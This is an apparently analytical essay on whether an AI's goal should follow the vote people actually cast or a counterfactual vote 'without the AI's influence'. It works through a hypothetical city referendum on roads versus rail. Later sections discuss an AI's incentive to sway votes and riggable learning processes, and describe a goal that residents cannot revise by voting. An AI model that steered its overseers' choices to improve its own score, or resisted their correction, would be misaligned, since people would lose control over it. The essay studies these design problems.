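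Without the tutors, these residents would have been educated some other way, perhaps in large classes with human teachers, in church schools, or at home with a parent. They would have made different friends and taken different jobs, and some would have left the city. How they would have voted on rail depends on which education they got, but nobody had planned a particular alternative, so no single one is the education they "would have had".

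The city could specify the alternative, such as the school curriculum of 2020 with human teachers. There might then be a fact about how the residents would have voted, although no one could know it. But it would be a fact about people who know and value different things from the actual residents, so the actual residents would have little reason to care about it. Few people think that an adult's real opinions are the ones she would hold if she had gone to a different school.

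### Income that AI produces

Suppose AI systems do most of a country's paid work, and the citizens vote on how to share the income. They can choose equal payments to everyone, larger payments to people who lost their jobs, or better public services.

Without AI, there would be no such income and no such vote, so under the absence counterfactual the citizens would have decided nothing. That answer is clear but irrelevant, because an AI that has to share out the income cannot use it to decide how.

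The obvious fix is to ask what citizens would have decided if they had the income but not the AI's advice about it. That question is sensible, but their information about the income may also come from AI. If it does, we again have to decide what would replace it.

Another idea is to look at how people have shared similar windfalls. Alaska pays its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, while Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund that helps to pay for public services. Both governments answered to voters, but their policies point to different mandates. The oil also didn't take over anybody's job, and losing jobs to AI is likely to be what many citizens care about most.

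### The missing comparison group

Researchers usually find out what something does by comparing people who have it with people who don't. This becomes difficult once nearly everyone uses the AI or talks to someone who does.

Suppose a share u of adults uses AI for political information, and each adult discusses politics with five others chosen at random. The share who neither use it nor discuss politics with a user is (1 − u)⁶. At the 8% that Pew found, that share is 61%. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot for some purpose, up from 33% in 2024. If they all started to use one for politics, fewer than 2% of adults would neither use one nor discuss politics with a user.

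Real friends resemble each other, so more people than this would have no contact, but they would be an unusual group. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing younger adults with older ones.

Contact between users and non-users also hides the effect researchers want to measure. Suppose the AI raises support for roads by 10 points among users and, because they talk to their neighbours, by 6 points among non-users. A comparison of the two groups would show an effect of 4 points, but if 80% of residents are users, the AI has raised total support by 9.2 points.

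Even people who avoid the AI and its users may read text written with AI in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) warns that reliance on similarly trained models could narrow the range of ideas people express in public. That would affect everyone who follows public debate, and no single conversation with a chatbot would reveal it.

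Researchers can still measure part of the effect if some places get the technology earlier than others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this method to study television. By 2000, cable companies had added Fox News in some American towns but not others. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) estimated that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it.

The city could release its AI in half the districts a year before the rest. If support for roads rose from 50% to 56% in the early districts and from 50% to 52% in the late ones, the AI's estimated effect would be 4 points. This assumes that both halves would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that little news passes between them. Researchers could also observe what people in the late districts use in place of the AI, instead of having to guess.

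The city would learn the effect of a year's delay while everything else stays in place. The comparison would not measure effects that reached both halves, such as a change in how the regional newspaper covers transport, or the effects of growing up with the AI. It would end when the late districts caught up.

For some AI products, there is almost no country left without the product to compare against. The Reuters Institute notes that by March 2026 Google had released its AI search summaries in every country in the survey except France. France is a poor comparison for all the others because it has its own parties and press, and people there can still get information from chatbots.

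When everyone has the AI, researchers can still switch off parts of it, as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT's memory. Experiments like theirs can find a feature that slants the answers, but they measure that feature's effect among people who use ChatGPT whether the feature is on or off.

### Television, neutral sources and older opinions

Defenders of the absence counterfactual can point out that newspapers and television raised the same problem. In Pew's survey, 58% of Americans aged 65 and over named television as their main source for the midterm results. Nobody can say how these people would have voted if they had never watched television, but few conclude that their votes mean nothing.

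The comparison with television is fair, but it supports using the actual vote more than the counterfactual one. Elections have worked without anyone knowing how people would have voted if they had never watched television, because officials count the votes people cast. An AI with a counterfactual goal, unlike a broadcaster, has to know what people would have chosen without its influence. An AI is also harder to check than television, since critics could all watch the same broadcast, while the Princeton researchers had to collect answers from inside 167 people's accounts.

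A more promising reply is that the city only needs to remove the AI's departures from a neutral source, so that residents keep their AI and its information without the slant. This works for a wrong deadline, because the correct one can replace it.

Summaries are harder to make neutral. A Marketplace reporter asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot and got much useful information. Claude summed up the measure as a way to give candidates more funding choices, while the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Either description could appear in an honest briefing, so somebody has to decide which is neutral before the city can remove the slant from the other.

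One way around this is to use a deliberative poll as the standard, as Hewitt and colleagues do, and count any effect of the AI that differs from the poll's as a departure from neutrality. That requires a poll on the same question, and it deals only with recent information. If the participants learned how to judge an argument from AI tutors, they will still rely on what they were taught, even in a perfectly balanced weekend of deliberation.

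The remaining reply is that the city can use opinions people held before the AI. About half of American adults had never used a chatbot in 2026, so there is still time to record those opinions. The record would help most where the AI is new, as with the recent news summary, because it would show which papers people read and how they voted before the AI arrived.

Opinions change quickly, however, often for reasons unrelated to AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who at least moderately trust federal agencies for information about the government rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. An AI that used the 2024 answers to predict who would believe an official rail forecast in 2026 would have wrongly expected Democrats to be more likely to believe it than Republicans.

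It may help to record how people make choices as well as what they choose. How much longer a resident would travel for a lower fare probably changes more slowly than her opinion of a particular rail plan. But the electorate also changes. If new voters replace 2% of the old ones each year, about a third of the electorate will be new after twenty years. Residents who grew up with the AI have no opinions from before it to record, and nobody has earlier opinions about an income that did not yet exist.

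## How choosing the counterfactual chooses the outcome

Suppose the city holds a referendum in which 100 voters decide whether to give the planning AI the road mandate. If they vote no, it gets the rail mandate. The AI has worked for the city for three years and explains the question to anyone who asks. Suppose also that the city knows exactly how the vote would have gone in four other situations, so bad estimates and missing facts can't affect the result.

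| Situation | Yes | No | Abstain | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 56 | 44 | 0 | Roads |
| Nobody ever built the AI | 46 | 54 | 0 | Rail |
| The AI stays silent on this question | 41 | 39 | 20 | Roads |
| A rival AI stands in its place | 49 | 51 | 0 | Rail |
| The voters are better informed | 58 | 42 | 0 | Roads |

Ordinary causes could produce all of these figures. If nobody had built the AI, twelve yes voters would not have spent three years reading about transport in terms of minutes saved. They would have thought about fares and walking distances and voted no. Two no voters would have voted yes, because their bus meets their train only under the AI's timetable. That leaves 46 votes for roads.

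If the AI had stayed silent on the question, nobody would have changed sides, but twenty people who needed help with the wording would have stayed at home. Fifteen of them are yes voters and five are no voters, so roads would have won by 41 to 39. (If the city required a yes from most of the 100 voters, instead of most of those who turn out, the same 41 votes would have lost.)

The rival AI describes each plan by its monthly cost to a household. Nine yes voters would have switched to no because of the price of a second car, and two no voters would have switched to yes because of the rail fares, so roads would have lost 49 to 51. If voters had instead had accurate figures and a few weeks of hearings, six no voters would have switched to yes after learning how many bridges are too low for the trains, and four yes voters would have switched to no after seeing a flood map of the ring road. Roads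 would then have won 58 to 42.

The AI moved ten votes towards roads compared with a city that never had it, and seven compared with a city that had its rival instead. Roads got two fewer votes than they would have in a better-informed city. All three comparisons are correct and involve the same voters, so whoever decides what "without the AI's influence" means also decides whether the city gets roads or rail.

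### What each baseline favours

Under the never-built baseline, people's opinions count as their own only if they would have held them if life had gone on as it did before the AI. This has some appeal, since nobody asked the residents whether they wanted to start thinking in minutes. But it also excludes anything useful they learned from the AI.

The silent baseline favours the status quo. Under it, the habit of counting minutes counts as part of who the voters are now, and only a fresh briefing counts as influence. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that preferring something because it is already in place can be rational, though many economists and philosophers assume it is not. For instance, there is reason to keep existing things that have value. A city's residents might see the shared knowledge they have built up in this way, but a resident who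 thinks the AI planted the habit will find the argument less convincing.

Using a rival AI as the counterfactual favours market competition, because it treats what another company would have supplied as the fair standard. The comparison cannot detect any slant that the two products share. If both AIs ignore people who walk to work, it shows no influence on that point, however many votes that omission changes.

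The better-informed baseline favours expertise. Even if full information were possible, somebody would have to certify the figures and choose the experts. Residents who distrust the transport department may not accept that an electorate it has briefed is a better version of themselves.

### Baselines in law and ethics

These examples suggest a general argument that no baseline is neutral. To say that the AI influenced the vote, we have to compare it with the vote in another situation, which will contain influences of its own, such as newspapers, laws and habits. If we remove the AI's influence but leave those in place, we imply that voters can fairly complain about the AI's influence but not the others, which is a judgement about what voters are owed.

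Lawyers have long had this argument. Sunstein (1993), in *The Partial Constitution*, complains that American constitutional law treats the status quo as neutral and just, and any departure from it as partisan. His definition of the status quo, quoted in Bennett (1994), *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, includes people's existing property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences. Sunstein replies that the law helped to create all of these. A broadcaster can keep a speaker off the air only because property law gives it that right, so a government that leaves broadcasters alone has still decided who gets to speak.

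The choice of baseline can also determine whether a government is punishing someone. Suppose it pays welfare only to people who refrain from criticising it. This penalises people for speaking if they are entitled to the welfare, but otherwise it can look like a gift offered on a condition. Sunstein argued in *Why the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine is an Anachronism* (1990) that the legal doctrine on such conditions belongs to a time when judges treated the common law as the natural baseline.

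He tells a similar story about the early twentieth century, when the Supreme Court struck down laws on wages and working hours. On his account, the judges saw the common law as part of nature and government inaction as the baseline. David Bernstein disputes that history in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. The argument about baselines can still hold if Bernstein is right about the judges, since the law creates property rights whatever the judges believed.

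In the city's case, this is a reason not to treat the AI's silence as simply not interfering, because the law also shapes what voters hear from everyone else.

Bennett's main objection is that Sunstein offers no definite replacement for the status quo as a baseline. Sunstein wants "reason" to set the baseline but never specifies what counts as a good enough reason. Sunstein also defends private property at length because it gives people stability and independence from the state, and he is much keener to regulate broadcasters than newspapers. Bennett thinks only some respect for existing arrangements could explain that difference. If he is right, showing that one baseline is biased doesn't produce an unbiased one, and the critic may keep relying on the old baseline without noticing.

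As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Philosophers need a baseline to tell the two apart, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. In a 1969 article, Robert Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the course of events people would normally expect, from a moral one, the course of events that morality requires.

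The two standards usually give the same result. A robber who demands money at gunpoint is making a threat by either one, because people normally don't get shot for keeping their money and nobody should be. The standards give different results in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no particular reason. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating only if the slave does a certain thing, and that he will skip it if the slave does. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is no beatings and no slavery.

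Nozick proposed using whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him. Some critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide. The rule would be even harder to apply in the city, where there are 100 recipients, and those who want rail will prefer a different baseline from those who want roads, because each group will prefer one that leads to the outcome it wants.

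Harry Frankfurt's version is closer to the absence counterfactual. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls it the "subtraction baseline" and gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than last week, but he is only making a poorer offer, not threatening them, because without him they couldn't buy his goods at any price.

The result of subtracting an influence depends on how much we subtract. Kiener describes a case from David Zimmerman in which somebody offers a person a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. If we take away only the offer, the person has no job, so the offer improves their position. If we take away everything the employer has done, the person might already have a better job. The city must likewise decide whether to remove only the AI's briefing, which gives it roads by 41 to 39, or the whole three years,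 which gives it rail by 54 to 46.

Zimmerman says his statistical baseline is morally neutral, and Serena Olsaretti says the same of hers, which rests on an objective list of needs. They have a point, since we can find out what normally happens on a slave owner's estate without approving of it, just as we can describe a city with a silent AI without saying that silence is good. But Kiener notes that those who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent, and that explaining that may take a value judgement. Similarly, "Roads would have won 41 to 39 if the AI had been silent" may be a plain fact, but "so the AI should build roads" adds a judgement that this is the comparison that ought to count.

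### When a value judgement is smuggled in

The complaint that counterfactual goals smuggle in values runs together three claims:

- Every baseline has effects, because using it instead of another can change the mandate.
- Every baseline needs a value judgement, because somebody has to decide that it is the right one for setting the AI's goal.
- The judgement is hidden, because the people affected can't see that anyone made it.

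The claim about effects is nearly a truism. Kanwal and Tran draw on research into how people form preferences to argue that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, since any design makes some actions easier and others harder. But having an effect isn't a fault in itself. The rule that the prosecution must prove its case changes many criminal verdicts, yet few people think it brings a hidden value into the trial.

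The claim about value judgements is stronger. The only way I can see to try to avoid them is to draw the baseline by lot, but a lottery still involves them, because somebody has to decide which baselines to include and each is treated as equally worthy. But judges and assemblies routinely make value judgements, and they do so openly.

Choosing a counterfactual smuggles in a value judgement only if that judgement is hidden. Suppose the city announces that the voters would have chosen roads without the AI's influence. This presents a choice about values as a finding about voters. The city could instead explain that it wanted to keep the habits its residents have now, so it asked what they would have decided if the AI had been silent, and that they would have chosen rail if nobody had built the AI. This second notice would disclose the value judgement, though the figures and the mandate would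 be the same.

An engineer could make this choice unintentionally, because the phrase "without the AI's influence" sounds complete. They could program the silent baseline without realising that there were others. Revel and Pénigaud find a similar problem in polls and other tools used to represent a group's views. All of these tools depend on assumptions about what makes a result representative, which their designers rarely state.

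The distinction also helps Sunstein against Bennett. Bennett finds it odd that someone who attacks the status quo as a baseline should defend existing property. But Sunstein allows a government to keep the status quo if it has independent reasons for doing so. What he objects to is treating it as the one arrangement that needs no reasons. (This does nothing to meet Bennett's other complaint, that almost anything seems to count as a reason.)

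### Acting only where the baselines agree

One remedy is for the AI to do only what every baseline supports, so that it doesn't have to choose one. In the referendum, the baselines disagree about the mandate, since two of the four lead to roads and two to rail, but they might still agree about smaller things.

Carroll and colleagues have a formal version of this idea for a person whose preferences can change. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if, for every reward function θ that the person could come to have:

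EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

EU_θ(π) is the total score that θ is expected to give policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The rule deals with normative ambiguity by letting the AI influence people only if none of their possible selves would rather it had done nothing.

In the city, the two mandates can play the part of the possible selves. Suppose the available plans score as follows:

| Plan | Score under the road mandate | Score under the rail mandate |
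|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, with the AI still running the buses | 20 | 20 |
| New roads | 90 | 5 |
| New rail line | 10 | 60 |
| Rebuild the level crossing | 30 | 25 |

The new roads fail the test because they score worse than doing nothing under the rail mandate, and the rail line fails for the same reason under the road mandate. Rebuilding the level crossing passes because it helps both drivers and trains. Doing nothing always passes, since it can't be worse than itself. To keep the AI from needlessly doing nothing, Carroll and colleagues add a tie-break called Pareto efficiency. The AI must not choose a policy if another passing policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. This rules out doing nothing, so the AI rebuilds the crossing.

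Without the level crossing, the AI would have nothing to do. Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism the main drawback of their proposal. Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for both Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who would have been glad of the nudge to exercise. They suggest that if no helpful action passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

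Adding more baselines can make this worse, because a new baseline may bring a new veto and can never remove an old one. Suppose a resident proposes that the AI also consider how people would have voted if nobody had ever built a main road through the city. Those voters might have cared most about quiet streets and scored the level crossing below doing nothing. Anyone who wants the city to stay as it is can keep proposing baselines until no plan passes. Critics of the economist James Buchanan, who favoured unanimity for changes to a constitution, similarly complained that this rule lets a single objector keep the existing rules in place.

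The test also depends on what counts as doing nothing. All the reward functions have to agree on how a plan compares with doing nothing, and a planning AI could do nothing in more than one way. The table assumes that it keeps running the buses. If it switched itself off instead, the timetable would break down, and the city might score only 8 under the road mandate and 3 under the rail mandate. The new roads, with 90 and 5, and the rail line, with 10 and 60, would then both pass. Neither is better than the other under both mandates, so the city would again have to choose between roads and rail.

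Carroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They assume that a do-nothing policy exists, and advise particular caution about influence where that policy is hard to specify. They say designers face a trade-off between conservative rules that may privilege inaction and difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. A rule of agreement is useful for finding things like the level crossing, but when the baselines disagree, it leaves the decision to whoever defined "doing nothing".

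### Averaging the baselines

The AI could also average the results across the baselines. The lead for roads would have been −8 if nobody had built the AI, +2 if it had stayed silent, −2 with the rival and +16 with better-informed voters. The average is +2, so roads wins.

That result rests entirely on the better-informed voters, since the other three average −2.7. If w is the weight on the better-informed baseline and the other three share the rest equally, the average lead for roads is:

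16w − (8/3)(1 − w)

This is zero when w is one seventh, or about 14%. The city gets roads if it gives expertise more weight than that, and rail if it gives less. Choosing the weight still means deciding how far to trust experts, just as choosing the baseline did.

Even with equal weights, which look impartial, the result depends on how the city lists the baselines. Suppose there are two rival AIs on the market, and the second would have produced a vote of 44 to 56. If the city lists them separately, market competition takes up two of the five entries, and roads loses with an average lead of −0.8. If it lists them together as "a rival AI", that entry averages −7, the overall average is +0.75, and roads wins again. The result also depends on what the city averages. If it counts only which option wins under each baseline, the original four end in a tie.

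Evidence about the voters can't determine how to weight the baselines, because each baseline is the correct answer to a different question. Such evidence couldn't determine how to weigh a secret ballot against a public vote either. Better evidence could improve the weights if the baselines were rival guesses about one fact, such as where residents would have looked for news.

A city that can't agree on one baseline may still be able to agree on a mixture, and small changes to the weights matter less when the baselines give less sharply opposed results. But the city should fix the weights before it sees the figures, because anyone who already knows about the one-seventh threshold can choose the mandate by setting the weight at 13% or 15%.

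### Letting the voters choose the baseline

If the baseline depends on values, the people whose values are at stake are the obvious ones to choose it, but the AI could influence their choice. If the city held a preliminary vote on which baseline to use, the AI would presumably explain the options in that vote too, and it would have the same reason to steer the result. The city could ask which baseline the voters would have chosen without the AI's influence, but that question requires a baseline for the preliminary vote. If the voters choose that baseline as well, the city needs another one for the vote in which they choose it.

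Whether this regress does any harm depends on how much each choice affects the one below it. With the original scores of 90 and 60, each rise of ten percentage points in the probability of roads adds three points to the AI's expected score. Suppose the preliminary vote is between the never-built baseline, which leads to rail, and the better-informed one, which leads to roads. Because the baseline settles the mandate, raising the chance of the better-informed baseline by ten percentage points also adds three points. This may well be easier for the AI. Fewer people have opinions about default policies than about trains, so a briefing before the preliminary vote might raise that chance by thirty percentage points and add nine points to the AI's expected score.

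One level further up, the stakes may be lower. Suppose the voters would have a 60% chance of choosing the better-informed baseline under one way of removing the AI's influence and a 40% chance under another. Shifting the choice between these two ways by ten points changes the probability of roads by only two points, which is worth 0.6 to the AI. If the next level up has the same 20-point difference, the gain there is 0.12. The incentive shrinks with each level, although it would stay just as strong if every choice completely settled the one below.

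The regress can also stop. Suppose about 70 of the 100 voters would choose the better-informed baseline whether the AI had never existed, had stayed silent or had given way to a rival. Then the city doesn't need to decide which of these to use for the preliminary vote. But voters under each baseline might instead choose that same baseline. Voters who had never lived with the AI might distrust it and choose the never-built baseline, while voters fresh from weeks of expert hearings might choose the better-informed one. The preliminary vote would then only confirm the baseline the city had used to hold it.

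A more reliable way to stop it is to hold the preliminary vote without the AI's help, before the AI has any goal that depends on the result. A regress of a sort remains, because nobody voted on the rules for that vote, but every constitution has this gap and countries manage with it. The regress is dangerous in the city because the adviser stands to gain from the answer and takes part in every round. If the adviser is kept out of one round, early enough, it has nothing left to manipulate in the rounds above that one.

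The preliminary vote should also come before anyone estimates which result each baseline leads to. Once the table at the start of this section is public, the 56 people who want roads and the 44 who want rail can each pick a baseline that leads to the result they want. The vote then repeats the referendum, including all of the AI's influence on it.

The result of an early vote without the AI would still depend on how the question was worded. The city could ask whether the AI should "ignore its own effect on you" or "ignore what you have learned in the last three years", and both describe the never-built baseline. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favored a medical treatment more when its results were given as survival rates instead of death rates. This effect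 of wording makes the choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary, but that is a lesser problem than manipulation as long as the person who writes the question has no stake in the answer.

### Publishing the baseline and its reasons

The last remedy is to keep the value judgement and state it openly. Revel and Pénigaud recommend something like this for AI tools that represent a group's views. They want designers to make their choices explicit, so that people can judge whether those choices are legitimate, consent to them where relevant, and question or revise them later.

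For the referendum, the city would first publish a full description of the baseline, including when the imagined situation begins and what the voters read in it, and say who chose it and why. It would wait until after that to publish the estimates for the baselines it rejected, which would let everyone see that the never-built baseline leads to rail.

This lets residents see which previously hidden judgement led to roads, and argue about it. It also makes it harder for the city or the AI to switch baselines quietly once the figures are in. Critics also have something specific to check. For example, the company that made the rival AI could point out that its product no longer describes plans by their monthly cost.

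Publication does much less to improve the judgement itself. A city could announce a baseline that ignores everyone under forty, and publication would only make the injustice easier to find. It also doesn't settle the disagreement. A resident who thinks the AI planted the habit of counting minutes can understand the city's reasons for the silent baseline and still believe that the city has let the AI keep what it gained through three years of influence. If the notice is eighty pages long, most residents will probably rely on a chatbot to explain it.

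There is also a respectable reason for choosing each of the four baselines, so a city that wanted roads all along could pick the better-informed baseline and write a sincere-sounding page about expertise. Revel and Pénigaud list the "post-rationalizing" of political outcomes among the dangerous uses of AI-generated collective judgements. Bennett's method with Sunstein suggests checking whether the stated reason also governs cases where its author might not like the result. If the city appeals to expertise when it wants roads, it should use the same baseline next year for a housing plan that the experts dislike, or explain how housing differs. Since one published reason proves little about the city's motives, residents could judge the city better after a dozen decisions under the same published rule.

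## When the counterfactual decision and the actual vote disagree

Suppose the city holds a referendum and rail beats roads by 60% to 40%. The planning AI has a counterfactual goal, with a baseline the city published in advance. It calculates that without its influence the residents would have chosen roads by 52% to 48%. Nobody tampered with the count, and the AI wasn't trying to steer anyone. It spent the year answering questions about both plans, and its answers moved twelve voters in every hundred from roads to rail. Suppose also that this calculation is right, though such calculations can easily be wrong or biased. The AI still has to plan for either the actual vote or the counterfactual one.

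The case for rail is that the residents chose it. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes the view that democratic laws can bind people because everyone had an equal say in making them, even if another system would have made better laws, but nobody has a say in an imagined vote. Revel and Pénigaud add that voting makes people's equality visible, because everyone knows the rule and knows that everyone else does. Residents can't check an AI's inference about them in the same way, so they can't give informed consent to it. They also can't hold the AI responsible as they could an elected official.

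One argument for building roads is that the AI produced the majority for rail, so the result may reflect the AI's influence more than the residents' own views. Another is that the city adopted the counterfactual rule so that the AI would gain nothing by persuading people. If the city gives way whenever the real vote disagrees, the real vote sets the goal, and training can again reward an AI for swaying it. Similarly, a promise never to pay ransoms deters kidnappers only if the government keeps it even when doing so is painful. But this incentive argument is a reason to protect future votes, and it may not satisfy residents who have to live with the wrong plan now.

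### A contract that nobody made

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agreement that nobody made can bind anyone. Much of the debate concerns the "original position" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or place in it. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

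Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first can say, "You would have agreed to this if I had raised it before we started." Dworkin thinks this is only another way of saying that the proposal is fair. If the second player can show that it is unfair, he doesn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

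It also matters why someone would have agreed. Dworkin's player might have accepted a bad rule because he was eager for a game, and he can now say he was lucky nobody proposed it. In the city, perhaps roads would have won only because the old staff papers overstated the cost of rail, in which case the residents could say they were lucky to have asked the AI.

Another of Dworkin's examples fits the referendum even more closely. On Monday he doesn't know what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court shouldn't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. If the AI gave the twelve voters true information about rail, building roads is like forcing that sale, since it holds them to what they would have chosen before they learned it. If the AI misled them, its answers were more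 like a false valuation that leads the owner to refuse a good offer. The buyer still couldn't take the painting, but he could show the owner that the valuation was false and make the offer again.

The city has a good reply if it adopted the counterfactual rule in a real vote in January. Dworkin accepts that a real contract gives a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed. The authority would then come from the January vote, and the imagined vote would only determine what the rule requires.

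A later majority of residents might be able to cancel the rule, since the residents promised one another to follow it and the AI has no claim on them. But the 40% who voted for roads could object that they relied on the rule and that the AI's influence produced the majority that wants to drop it.

Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes a state's legitimacy from its authority. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands create duties. The January vote might permit the city to build roads without giving residents a duty to help, for example by selling their front gardens to make room.

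### Agreement as a test of reasons

In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says the original position matters because it embodies conditions that "we do in fact accept", or that argument could persuade us to accept. Most people agree, for instance, that nobody should design the rules of society to favour their own talents. Imagining people who don't know their talents helps work out what follows from that. Rawls didn't claim that the original position binds people as if they had signed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls it a hypothetical perspective for reasoning about the most basic principles of justice.

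Residents could use the imagined referendum to test reasons in a similar way. Those who changed sides could ask whether they accept the condition "decide as though the AI had never told you that". They would probably accept it for a misleading figure and reject it for a true one. But this tests each reason separately and gives no special weight to the overall result of 52% for roads. Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin's own theory of justice also relies on imagined choices. Dworkin asks, for example, what insurance people would buy against disability if they all faced the same risk. So his objection does not rule out hypothetical choices that help people reason about fairness.

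### Consent that people ought to give

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that a person who refuses to consent to someone's authority can be under it anyway, if the refusal was wrong. He calls this normative consent. Most people agree that consent at gunpoint is null, meaning that it changes nothing, and Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal can be null too. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help her with the injured. The passenger refuses to take her orders, but Estlund thinks he is under her authority just as if he had consented.

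Normative consent depends on what people ought to accept, so a prediction of how they would have voted can't establish it. The residents may well have a duty to accept some protection against an AI that sways elections, but it doesn't follow that they have to accept this particular one when the city could hold another vote instead.

Edmundson (2011) argues that normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. Hall, in a dissertation on Estlund's theory, argues that even if normative consent could justify obligation, it would bind people to procedures valued for reaching correct answers rather than to democratic ones. If Hall is right, an AI with better judgement than the voters might have a claim to overrule both the imagined vote and the real one.

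The idea of null consent also weakens the case for roads. If the AI's influence made the vote for rail null, the city is in the position it would be in if nobody had voted, so it hasn't consented to roads either. Similarly, voiding a contract signed under threat doesn't create a contract for the opposite.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Dworkin makes an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later condemns it. Dworkin reasons that the man's will "was inclined towards the decision" when the doctor made it, so the man lost nothing by not being asked. Medicine has a standard for such cases, substituted judgement, under which a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have.

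Researchers can't find out what an unconscious patient wants. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, they usually describe imaginary illnesses to people who can still answer and ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

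Surrogates in that review were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law assigned. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found that agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no significant improvement, while a few of the studies in the dementia review did. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks may only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. That would be worrying, because surrogates would become more willing to answer without becoming more accurate.

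Even a high score can hide poor predictions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were 96% accurate about whether a stroke patient would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians adjust for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce and 1 for perfect agreement:

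κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

When the choice was between the drug and a type of clinical trial, kappa fell to −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance. Their own attitudes may partly explain this. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in respecting their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

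Doctors rely on these predictions because they have nothing better. Once the patient wakes up and can decide, the surrogate is no longer needed, however good her predictions were. It is harder if the patient is awake but confused, but doctors can often treat the confusion and then ask. An electorate that has just voted is like a patient who has woken up. If the AI misled the voters, the city can correct the mistake and ask them again.

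An electorate can still be temporarily unable to decide, like the patient. A flood may destroy a bridge before the assembly can meet. An emergency government may have suspended elections. People who aren't born yet can't vote on a railway that will open in 2060, although somebody has to consider what they would want. A public that had lost the ability to judge a briefing would be the closest match, but if it had relied on AI for a generation, there might be no fact about what it would have decided.

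### A goal that voters cannot revise

A patient who recovers can overrule her surrogate, but residents whose AI has a counterfactual goal can't overrule it by voting. If the AI builds the roads and three years later 80% of the residents vote to stop, it treats the vote only as evidence of how they would have voted without its influence.

The AI will still respond to some changes of mind. If the new vote shows that the AI misjudged the residents from the start, it will correct its estimate. If its goal refers to an imagined vote every year, it can also follow changes that would have happened anyway, such as a loss of interest in driving when fuel prices rise. But it will ignore whatever the residents learned from the AI or from living with its plan. They may have a very good reason to change course, such as finding out that the new road makes their homes unbearable.

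Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They write that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". This is because the AI can influence the people who make the changes. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* calls for collective input at many stages, including while the system is running. If a city gave its residents that control, its AI probably couldn't have an uninfluenceable goal.

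The choice is less stark if the city's aim is to stop the AI from profiting by persuasion. With two mandates, the AI's gain from steering a real vote is:

gain = change in the probability of a mandate × how much better the AI scores on it

With the original scores of 90 for roads and 60 for rail, the second factor is 30 points. A counterfactual goal makes the first factor zero, because the real vote no longer sets the mandate. The city could instead make the second factor zero by letting the real vote decide and adding 30 points to the AI's score whenever rail wins, so that the AI can expect 90 either way. The process would still be riggable by the formal definition, since the AI could change which goal it ends up with, but the AI would gain nothing by doing so.

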